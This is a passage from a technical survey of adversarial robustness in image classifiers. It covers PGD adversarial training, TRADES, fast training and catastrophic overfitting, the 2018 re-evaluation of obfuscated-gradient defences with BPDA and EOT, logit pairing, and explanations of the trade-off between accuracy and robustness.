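Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions. Many of their units have a kink where the gradient jumps, though training almost never lands exactly on one. More seriously, the loss is not concave in the perturbation, so PGD may find only a local maximum. Suppose it finds a perturbation with a loss of 1.0 and misses another with a loss of 1.5. An update that lowers the first loss to 0.9 might raise the second to 1.6, so the worst-case loss would rise even though the training loss fell.

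Mądry and colleagues answered that the theorem still holds within a smaller region where the perturbation PGD found is the true maximum. This guarantees progress only against attacks confined to that region. They also stated that the gradient at any true maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. This can fail when two perturbations tie, because lowering the loss at one may raise it at the other. Their case for the method therefore rests on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training and the networks withstood attacks they had not trained against.

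### The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and an attack of 40 steps of size 0.01. The network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. With ordinary training, the same network's accuracy fell to 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained network kept 94.0% accuracy against a version of PGD that used Carlini and Wagner's logit loss, so its robustness did not depend on the loss the attacker used.

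For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network in three ways and tested each version at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

An evaluator who tried only FGSM would have ranked the second network far ahead of the third. Tramèr and colleagues had proposed starting FGSM from a randomly shifted image to get around gradient masking, but this attack would not have exposed the second network either, since the network still scored 95.0%.

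PGD training lowered the network's clean accuracy by about eight percentage points, a drop that researchers later studied in its own right. Larger networks lost less accuracy. A narrower version of the same design classified only 79.4% of clean images correctly after PGD training, and 43.7% under attack. On MNIST, very small networks trained with PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training made networks of that size accurate.

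Mądry and colleagues also examined the MNIST network's first layer. It used only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three acted as a threshold, setting faint pixels to zero. A perturbation has no effect on a pixel that stays below the threshold. This works well on MNIST's nearly black-and-white images but would be much less useful on photographs. When they built such features into a network by hand and did not train it adversarially, PGD fooled it on every test image.

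Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks. RobustBench later used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to test a WideResNet-34-10 trained by their method. Its accuracy was 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under attack. The second figure is close to the 45.8% they had measured with PGD, whereas most other defences of the time had far lower accuracy under stronger attacks than had been published.

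### The cost of the inner loop

In ordinary training, each update takes one gradient pass, in which the computer runs a batch of images through the network and works backwards to compute the gradients. PGD training needs one pass for each attack step and another for the weights, so the seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took eight passes per update, and the 40-step training on MNIST took 41.

The added computation kept PGD training off ImageNet until 2018. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first such training at that scale, run on 53 machines, three of them held in reserve. It gives the rule of thumb that total time is roughly the ordinary training time multiplied by the number of attack steps.

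### TRADES

PGD training uses only adversarial images, so the trainer has no direct way to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors in two:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Clean error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right, but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. For several classes, in the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes, the loss is

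loss(x, y) + β · max over permitted δ of KL( p(x + δ), p(x) ),

where p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for image x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image and rewards correct answers. The second term, which does not use the correct label, penalises any change in the output inside the ball, and this pushes the decision boundary away from the image. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would incur no penalty from the second term, so only the first term trains it to tell images apart. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy.

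Suppose the network gives the earlier picture of a cat 67% for cat, 30% for dog and 3% for frog, and the worst perturbation changes this to 47%, 50% and 3%. The first term is 0.40. The divergence is just under 0.1, so with β = 6 the second term adds about 0.5. In practice, the trainer searches for the perturbation by taking a few PGD steps to increase the divergence. The search cannot start from the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is zero.

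Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 47% for the best of the earlier defences. They also won a 2018 competition that received around 2,000 submissions. RobustBench later measured 53.08% robust accuracy with AutoAttack and 84.92% accuracy on clean images, so the original evaluation overestimated robustness by about four points.

RobustBench lists WideResNet-34-10 models trained with TRADES and with PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues. The TRADES model has 2.2 points more clean error but 11.3 points less measured boundary error. The difference in loss function may not explain all of this. TRADES used a perturbation budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, and robust accuracy also depends on when training stops, because robust overfitting can reduce it late in a run.

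### Free and fast training

Several groups tried to get similar robustness with less computation. In free adversarial training, Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2019) used each backward pass to update both the weights and the image, since one pass can produce the gradients for both. They repeated every batch several times in a row to let the perturbation build up. Their WideResNet-34-10 has a clean accuracy of 86.11% and a robust accuracy of 41.47% on RobustBench.

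Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM training, which had produced 0% robustness in 2017, but started the attack from a random point in the ball. Their fast adversarial training needs two passes per update, one for the attack and one for the weights. A small residual network trained this way scored 83.34% on clean images and 43.21% under attack. That is within a point of Mądry and colleagues' method on a much larger network.

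Zhao and colleagues describe other researchers' methods, which start the single step from the perturbation of the previous batch, or from the one computed for the same image in the previous epoch (pass through the training data). The step then continues an earlier attack, which gives it some of the strength of several steps with the computation of one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

During fast training, a network can become steadily more robust for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, while still resisting the one-step attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

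In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM examples. Accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 25 batches, the steepest part of the fall took only 75 batches.

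In another recorded training run, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% over 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same batches, the direction of the FGSM training attack lost all resemblance to PGD's. FGSM had stopped finding damaging perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Danskin's theorem does not cover this failure to solve the inner maximisation.

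An attack with too few steps can fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD broke the network. The only warning was that the FGSM and PGD directions gradually diverged over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which someone checking once per epoch would miss.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, gives two accounts of the cause. In the first, some training perturbations meant to raise the loss fail to mislead the network. Training on these abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary, which in turn produces more of them. Lin adds a penalty to discourage them. In the second, the network comes to depend on shortcuts that defeat the training attack without providing real robustness. Lin disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during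 training.

Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed a different penalty, GradAlign, in 2020. It keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned, so that a single gradient step still gives a good estimate of the worst perturbation in the ball. Their small network has 43.93% robust accuracy and 79.84% clean accuracy on RobustBench.

Such remedies can work in one setting and fail in another. Pan compares about twenty fast methods under AutoAttack, using results from an earlier benchmark by Pan and Xin Yao. A method with Lin's penalty on abnormal examples averaged 47.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with little variation between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed.

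### Resetting the weights

Pan's own remedy acts on the network's weights. Many trainers already keep a running average of these weights, with recent values counting most. During the collapse, a network with the averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46%. Pan then tested networks at points between the averaged and the current weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but after the collapse, moving from the averaged to the current weights removed about 70% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to steer the optimiser back towards the averaged weights.

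The remedy is to check robustness on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy under ten-step PGD is more than eight points below its best so far, the trainer replaces the weights with their average. Pan combined this safeguard with a one-step method that penalises differences between the clean and adversarial logits. Over four runs on CIFAR-10, the combination averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and no run collapsed. The best earlier fast method in the comparison scored 50.10%.

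Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached practically the same result, 50.49%, but took about two hours per run instead of 1.05. Without averaging, it reached only 44.33%, so averaging may account for much of the strength of both methods. Pan also reports that the one-step method reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100 over four runs and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet over three, both slightly above multi-step training. The guard was never triggered in those runs, so these results come from the one-step method alone.

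The evidence for the guard itself is thin. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% without it. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, but the guard had to intervene in only one of them, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. When Pan raised the guard's threshold from eight points to ten in the run that needed rescuing, the guard acted one epoch later and the network finished at 7.94%. The guard also cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the average weights drift along with the current ones. In one of the unguarded runs that collapsed, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high to the end, so a guard that relied on those images would have missed the collapse.

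## Obfuscated gradients, 2018

By 2018 researchers normally tested a defence with PGD or with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and several new defences appeared to withstand both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. It found that most of the attacks had failed because they had no useful gradient to follow, as earlier attacks had against defensive distillation.

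### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues took every accepted paper whose authors claimed white-box robustness without proving it. This excluded two papers with provable guarantees and the paper on ensemble adversarial training, whose designers claimed only black-box robustness. Nine papers remained. One of them described a way to detect adversarial examples, but its authors had not intended the method as a defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model in its paper, so a successful attack refuted the claim its designers had made.

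Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues used this term for defences whose design necessarily spoils the gradient, as distinct from a network that learns to mislead gradient attacks when trained on FGSM examples. A defence shatters gradients if it makes them missing or wrong, for example by rounding pixel values. It makes them stochastic if it randomly changes the image or the network on every run. Gradients vanish or explode if the defence applies a network many times in a row, because the calculation then multiplies a long chain of derivatives.

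The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defence | Gradients | Images and budget | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet, L2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | none stated | 5% |
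| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 76.7% at half this budget | 0%, later corrected to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 0.005 | over 95% | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | usable | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
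| Cascade adversarial training | usable | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

An L∞ budget of 0.031 is almost equal to the usual 8/255. The two L2 budgets use normalised scales, so they cannot be compared with the usual 0.5. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, which makes the two results of 0% accuracy there more impressive.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Jacob Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the gradient is zero except at the jumps between levels. Buckman and colleagues wrote a special attack for these codes and measured the classifier's accuracy under it at 50%.

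Athalye and colleagues got around such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A gradient computation has a forward pass, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to the image, multiplying by the derivative of each layer. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged but, on the backward pass, replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function that gives roughly the same output.

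Many defences clean the image before classifying it, and the cleaning changes the image very little. When computing gradients, the attacker can therefore replace the cleaning step with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image.

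Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of six levels: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. An image has just two pixel values, 0.46 and 0.64, which the defence rounds to 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier's dog logit minus its cat logit is

2 · (first rounded value) − (second rounded value) − 0.3,

which gives 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the answer is cat. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. But 0.47 still rounds to 0.4, and 0.63 still rounds to 0.6. The true gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

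With BPDA, the attacker treats the rounding as the identity function on the backward pass. The gradient becomes 2 for the first value and −1 for the second, so the attacker raises the first and lowers the second. In steps of 0.03, the attack goes as follows:

| Step | Pixel values | Rounded values | Dog logit minus cat logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.46, 0.64 | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.1 | cat |
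| 1 | 0.49, 0.61 | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.1 | cat |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.6, 0.6 | +0.3 | dog |

The first step seems to have no effect, but the second moves the first value past 0.5, where its rounded value changes. This is why BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack.

The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. If the attacker left it out on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the difference after one step would appear to be 0.98 − 0.61 − 0.3 = +0.07, and the attacker would stop even though the real classifier still outputs "cat". Athalye and colleagues saw this happen with real defences, where replacing the layer on both passes was useless against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

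Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked thermometer encoding by replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope. This cut accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding. Buckman and colleagues had trained the network against a weaker attack, which did not make it robust to BPDA.

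Chuan Guo and colleagues had proposed five input transformations, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean pictures. BPDA with the identity function was enough to defeat JPEG compression. The patch method also makes random choices, so defeating it required both BPDA and the averaging method described in the next section.

The detector, by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, was a less obvious case. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours are spread out inside the network. This measure has a gradient, but following it moves the image relative to its current neighbours, which change as the image moves. Ma and colleagues had tried to evade the detector with this gradient and never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with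 high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switched off random units in each layer of a trained network every time it ran. Units with large outputs were more likely to stay on, and the method scaled up the remaining outputs to make up for the missing ones. An attacker who computes a gradient gets it for one random selection of units, and the network will use a different selection the next time.

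The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted a perturbation that would still fool a classifier when the angle, distance and lighting changed. They looked for a surface pattern that worked on average over many random views, then 3D-printed a turtle with that pattern. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

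The same idea works when the defender supplies the randomness. Let t stand for one random choice the defence might make. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all such choices, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ average of loss(t, x, y) ≈ (1/k) · [ ∇ₓ loss(t₁, x, y) + … + ∇ₓ loss(tₖ, x, y) ].

At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defence k times, averages the k gradients and moves the image along the average. The next step uses k new random choices, so the perturbation cannot depend on a few particular choices.

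Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.1, and the defence adds random noise to it with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 gradients reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1 and gives the right sign about 84% of the time.

Cihang Xie and colleagues had defended an ImageNet classifier by resizing each image and padding it with zeros, both at random. The strongest attack they tested used a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They thought an attack using many more sizes and positions was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new sizes and positions at each step of their attack and reached the target class on every image, counting an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

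*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrected a flaw in the 2018 attack on that defence. The original defence averages its output over many runs, but Carlini had left out the averaging when he rebuilt it. To keep the clean accuracy at about 83%, he had to draw twice as many units as the designers specified, which weakened the defence. The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct version, even after 10,000 steps.

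Dhillon and Carlini then noticed that adversarial examples made on the undefended network worked better than those made on the defended one. They switched to BPDA, keeping the pruning in the forward pass but removing it from the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion was therefore correct, although the experiment behind it was flawed. An attack on a rebuilt defence refutes the original claim only if the copy is faithful. They could find the mistake only because both groups had published their code. They also warned that BPDA follows an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack weaker if used carelessly.

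### Vanishing gradients and reparameterisation

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. PixelDefend goes through the image value by value and replaces each with the most probable one within a small permitted range. Each replacement affects the later ones, so a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,072 rounds, one per value.

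Differentiating through all these rounds is like differentiating through an extremely deep network. If each of 100 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.9, it would shrink to 0.00003 of its original size. With a factor of 1.1, it would grow almost 14,000-fold. Song and colleagues had dismissed an attack through the whole process for this reason and because of the computation needed. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the rounds, and their attack cut accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

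*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. For each input x, the defence runs gradient descent from several random starting points to find the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖². The classifier then receives G(z) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues listed the difficulty of attacking through the gradient descent loop as an advantage of the method.

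Reparameterisation avoids the loop by changing what the attacker searches over. An image that G can already produce should pass through the defence unchanged. The attacker therefore looks for an adversarial example among the generator's own images:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z)),

where the loss falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer. The gradient passes through G once and never enters the loop. Carlini and Wagner had used the same trick when they wrote pixel values in terms of tanh to keep them valid.

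The search succeeded on every image, with perturbations about 1.46 times as large as those needed for the undefended classifier. Reparameterisation showed that the principle behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but it only defeats an ideal version that finds the closest image exactly. The real defence uses gradient descent, which finds the closest image only approximately and so slightly changes even the generator's own images. Those changes undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. The problem of differentiating through a long loop returned years later, when designers began cleaning images with diffusion models.

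### Five warning signs

Designers could have found several of these failures in their own results. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for lack of a good gradient, none of which could appear if the attacks were working as well as they could.

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.
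- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker could always use the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another network.
- Attacks without a size limit do not always succeed. With no limit, the attacker could swap the image for a picture of something else. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack had succeeded less than 5% of the time.
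- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes are a very inefficient way to search, so gradients that do worse than 100,000 random tries must be misleading.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful. The larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, and many more.

Dhillon and colleagues reported the second sign without recognising it. At a budget of 4/255, the pruned network kept 76.7% accuracy under an iterative attack computed on it, but 50.8% under one computed on the unpruned network. They correctly explained that attacks on the pruned network were noisier and took more computation, but this also meant that 76.7% was too high an estimate of its robustness.

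If none of the signs appears, the attacks are consistent with one another, but they may all be weak. For example, noise in the gradient can slow an iterative attack without making it worse than a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues said their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample: parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. Its designers' evaluation found none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues applied it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255. The noise seemed to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy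 fell to 44.50%, so the noisy network was less robust than the one without noise. They recommended adding EOT to the checks but warned that this would not catch every case.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A network can also have a perfectly ordinary gradient that is hard to follow. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, published a month after the ICLR re-evaluation, Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow added a term to the adversarial training loss:

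training loss + λ · average of ‖logits(x) − logits(x + δ)‖².

The extra term pushes the network to give the clean and altered images similar scores for every class, not just the same answer. On ImageNet, with a large budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks of at most ten steps, compared with 3.9% for their version of PGD training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly reduced its accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack reached its target class 98.6% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that it was sometimes lower and bumpier than for an ordinary network. PGD needed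 more steps on this uneven loss surface but still found adversarial examples.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that the 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released. They had also trained the released network on clean images with the pairing term added, whereas their paper mainly recommended training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Engstrom and colleagues had therefore broken one version of the method.

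Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more versions, including two cheap ones from the same paper that need no adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of random pairs of clean images similar, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. These are their results on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 0.3:

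| Training | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The first column shows accuracy under the usual attack settings of the time. An evaluator who stopped there would have credited logit squeezing with 70.6% robust accuracy. Adversarial logit pairing held up far better than the two methods that need less computation, but adding it to adversarial training helped little. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

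### Why adversarial training survived

PGD adversarial training changes only the weights. The finished classifier has no rounding, randomness or loop, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly. The gradient is also useful to the attacker, since attacks that followed it succeeded on about half of the CIFAR-10 images. Mądry and colleagues had already run tests that would have revealed any of the five warning signs. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to fix in the attack, and their own evaluation left accuracy at 47%, no lower than the published figure.

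PGD training also seems to have avoided the gradient masking that FGSM training produced, since attacks much stronger than the one used in training lowered accuracy only moderately, as in the last column for MNIST.

Cascade adversarial training, which trains one network on adversarial examples computed on another, survived because its designers had claimed little for it. They tested it with Carlini and Wagner's attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method kept more than 70%.

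Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training only on L∞ perturbations gave limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

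## Why adversarial examples exist and what robustness costs, 2018 onwards

PGD adversarial training withstood the attacks of 2018, but it gave only partial robustness and lowered clean accuracy. The linearity argument of 2014 could not explain why a network trained directly against attacks still did so badly. Within about a year, overlapping groups of researchers at MIT offered three further explanations: too little training data, a conflict between accuracy and robustness, and predictive patterns that people do not see.

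### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) began with a wide residual network that lost most of its robustness on new images. The network, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, withstood attacks on practically all its training images but on only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%.

Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial two-class problem to find out whether more data could improve robustness. Each class has a typical example, which is a list of d numbers, and reversing the signs of one class's list gives the other's. Every actual example is its class's typical example plus random noise. They set the noise so that one example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, which uses that example as its weights.

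Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, the typical values are +1 or −1, and the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier learned from one example gives new examples an average score of about 10,000 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, which raises their average absolute value from 1 to about 4.07. An attacker who can change every input by 0.25 can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 10,200, which reduces accuracy to just under 50%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The same attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,400, and accuracy stays above 99%.

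In general, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly in proportion to

ε² · √d,

while one example remains enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, no learning method can do better, however much computation it uses. Their proof needs only one perturbation per class, and the same perturbation works against every learning method. The model therefore also produces adversarial examples that transfer.

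The kind of data matters as much as its dimension. In a second artificial problem, every input is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding perturbed inputs to the nearer of these values removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST resembles this problem, which is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' network having learned thresholds. When Schmidt and colleagues built thresholds into the first layer, MNIST networks needed far fewer images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

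They also trained on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This fits the theory but does not show how many images CIFAR-10 would need.

The extra images do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part needs labels. But more data may not restore clean accuracy. According to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proved that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

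### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust in Schmidt and colleagues' artificial problems, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed problem in which no classifier can be both, however much data is available.

Each example has a label of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose each example also has 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the label. A single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy alone will rely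 on the weak features.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This shifts each weak feature's mean from 0.03 in the right direction to 0.03 in the wrong one, so the average of these features is right only 0.1% of the time. The same budget cannot change the sign of the first feature.

The conflict comes from examples in which the first feature and the weak ones disagree. In unaltered data this happens about 5% of the time, and it is nearly always the first feature that is wrong. The attack makes the other 95% of examples look exactly like these, but now the first feature is right. A classifier cannot tell the two situations apart. Whenever it sees a disagreement, it has to follow one side or the other:

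| How often it follows the first feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 95% |
| 80% of the time | 96% | 76% |
| 20% of the time | 99% | 19% |
| Never | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier's robust accuracy here is at most 19 (95/5) times its clean error.

Real networks showed a similar pattern. These are the results for a residual network on CIFAR-10, which had 92.20% clean accuracy with ordinary training:

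| Budget in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, using clean images for half of each training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. With very little training data, particularly on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy appeared only as the training set grew, so too little data cannot be its whole cause.

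*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and finds that, among these too, the more accurate ones tend to fail under smaller perturbations. On its fitted curve, the L∞ perturbation needed to fool a classifier with 80% accuracy is roughly half that needed at 70%. The classifiers also differ in design, so accuracy itself may not be the cause.

### Whether the conflict is inherent

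Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real images do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. If images from different classes are far enough apart, the perturbation balls around them do not overlap, so some classifier can correctly label every point in every ball.

In CIFAR-10, the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220. The classes in MNIST, SVHN and a simplified version of ImageNet were also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

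Their proof constructs a classifier that computes the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still chooses cat.

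This classifier requires every possible image of a cat or dog. A real one is trained on only a sample, so a new cat image may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements apply to particular datasets, not to the full distribution the data came from.

In a sample of 60,000 examples from the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. An attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the separation test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in this problem. Separation in a dataset therefore shows that a robust classifier exists for those particular images, but not that anyone could learn one that works on new images.

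Yang and colleagues' experiments give better reason to blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. PGD training and TRADES both did much better on training images than on test images, a gap Schmidt and colleagues had also found. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed the gap and improved both clean and robust accuracy, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

People recognise objects accurately and are rarely fooled by small perturbations, which seems to make them a simpler counterexample. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people are less accurate than the best networks on some benchmarks. The networks may get their extra accuracy from fragile patterns that people ignore, and would lose it if robust training stopped them from using those patterns.

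### Predictive features that people do not use

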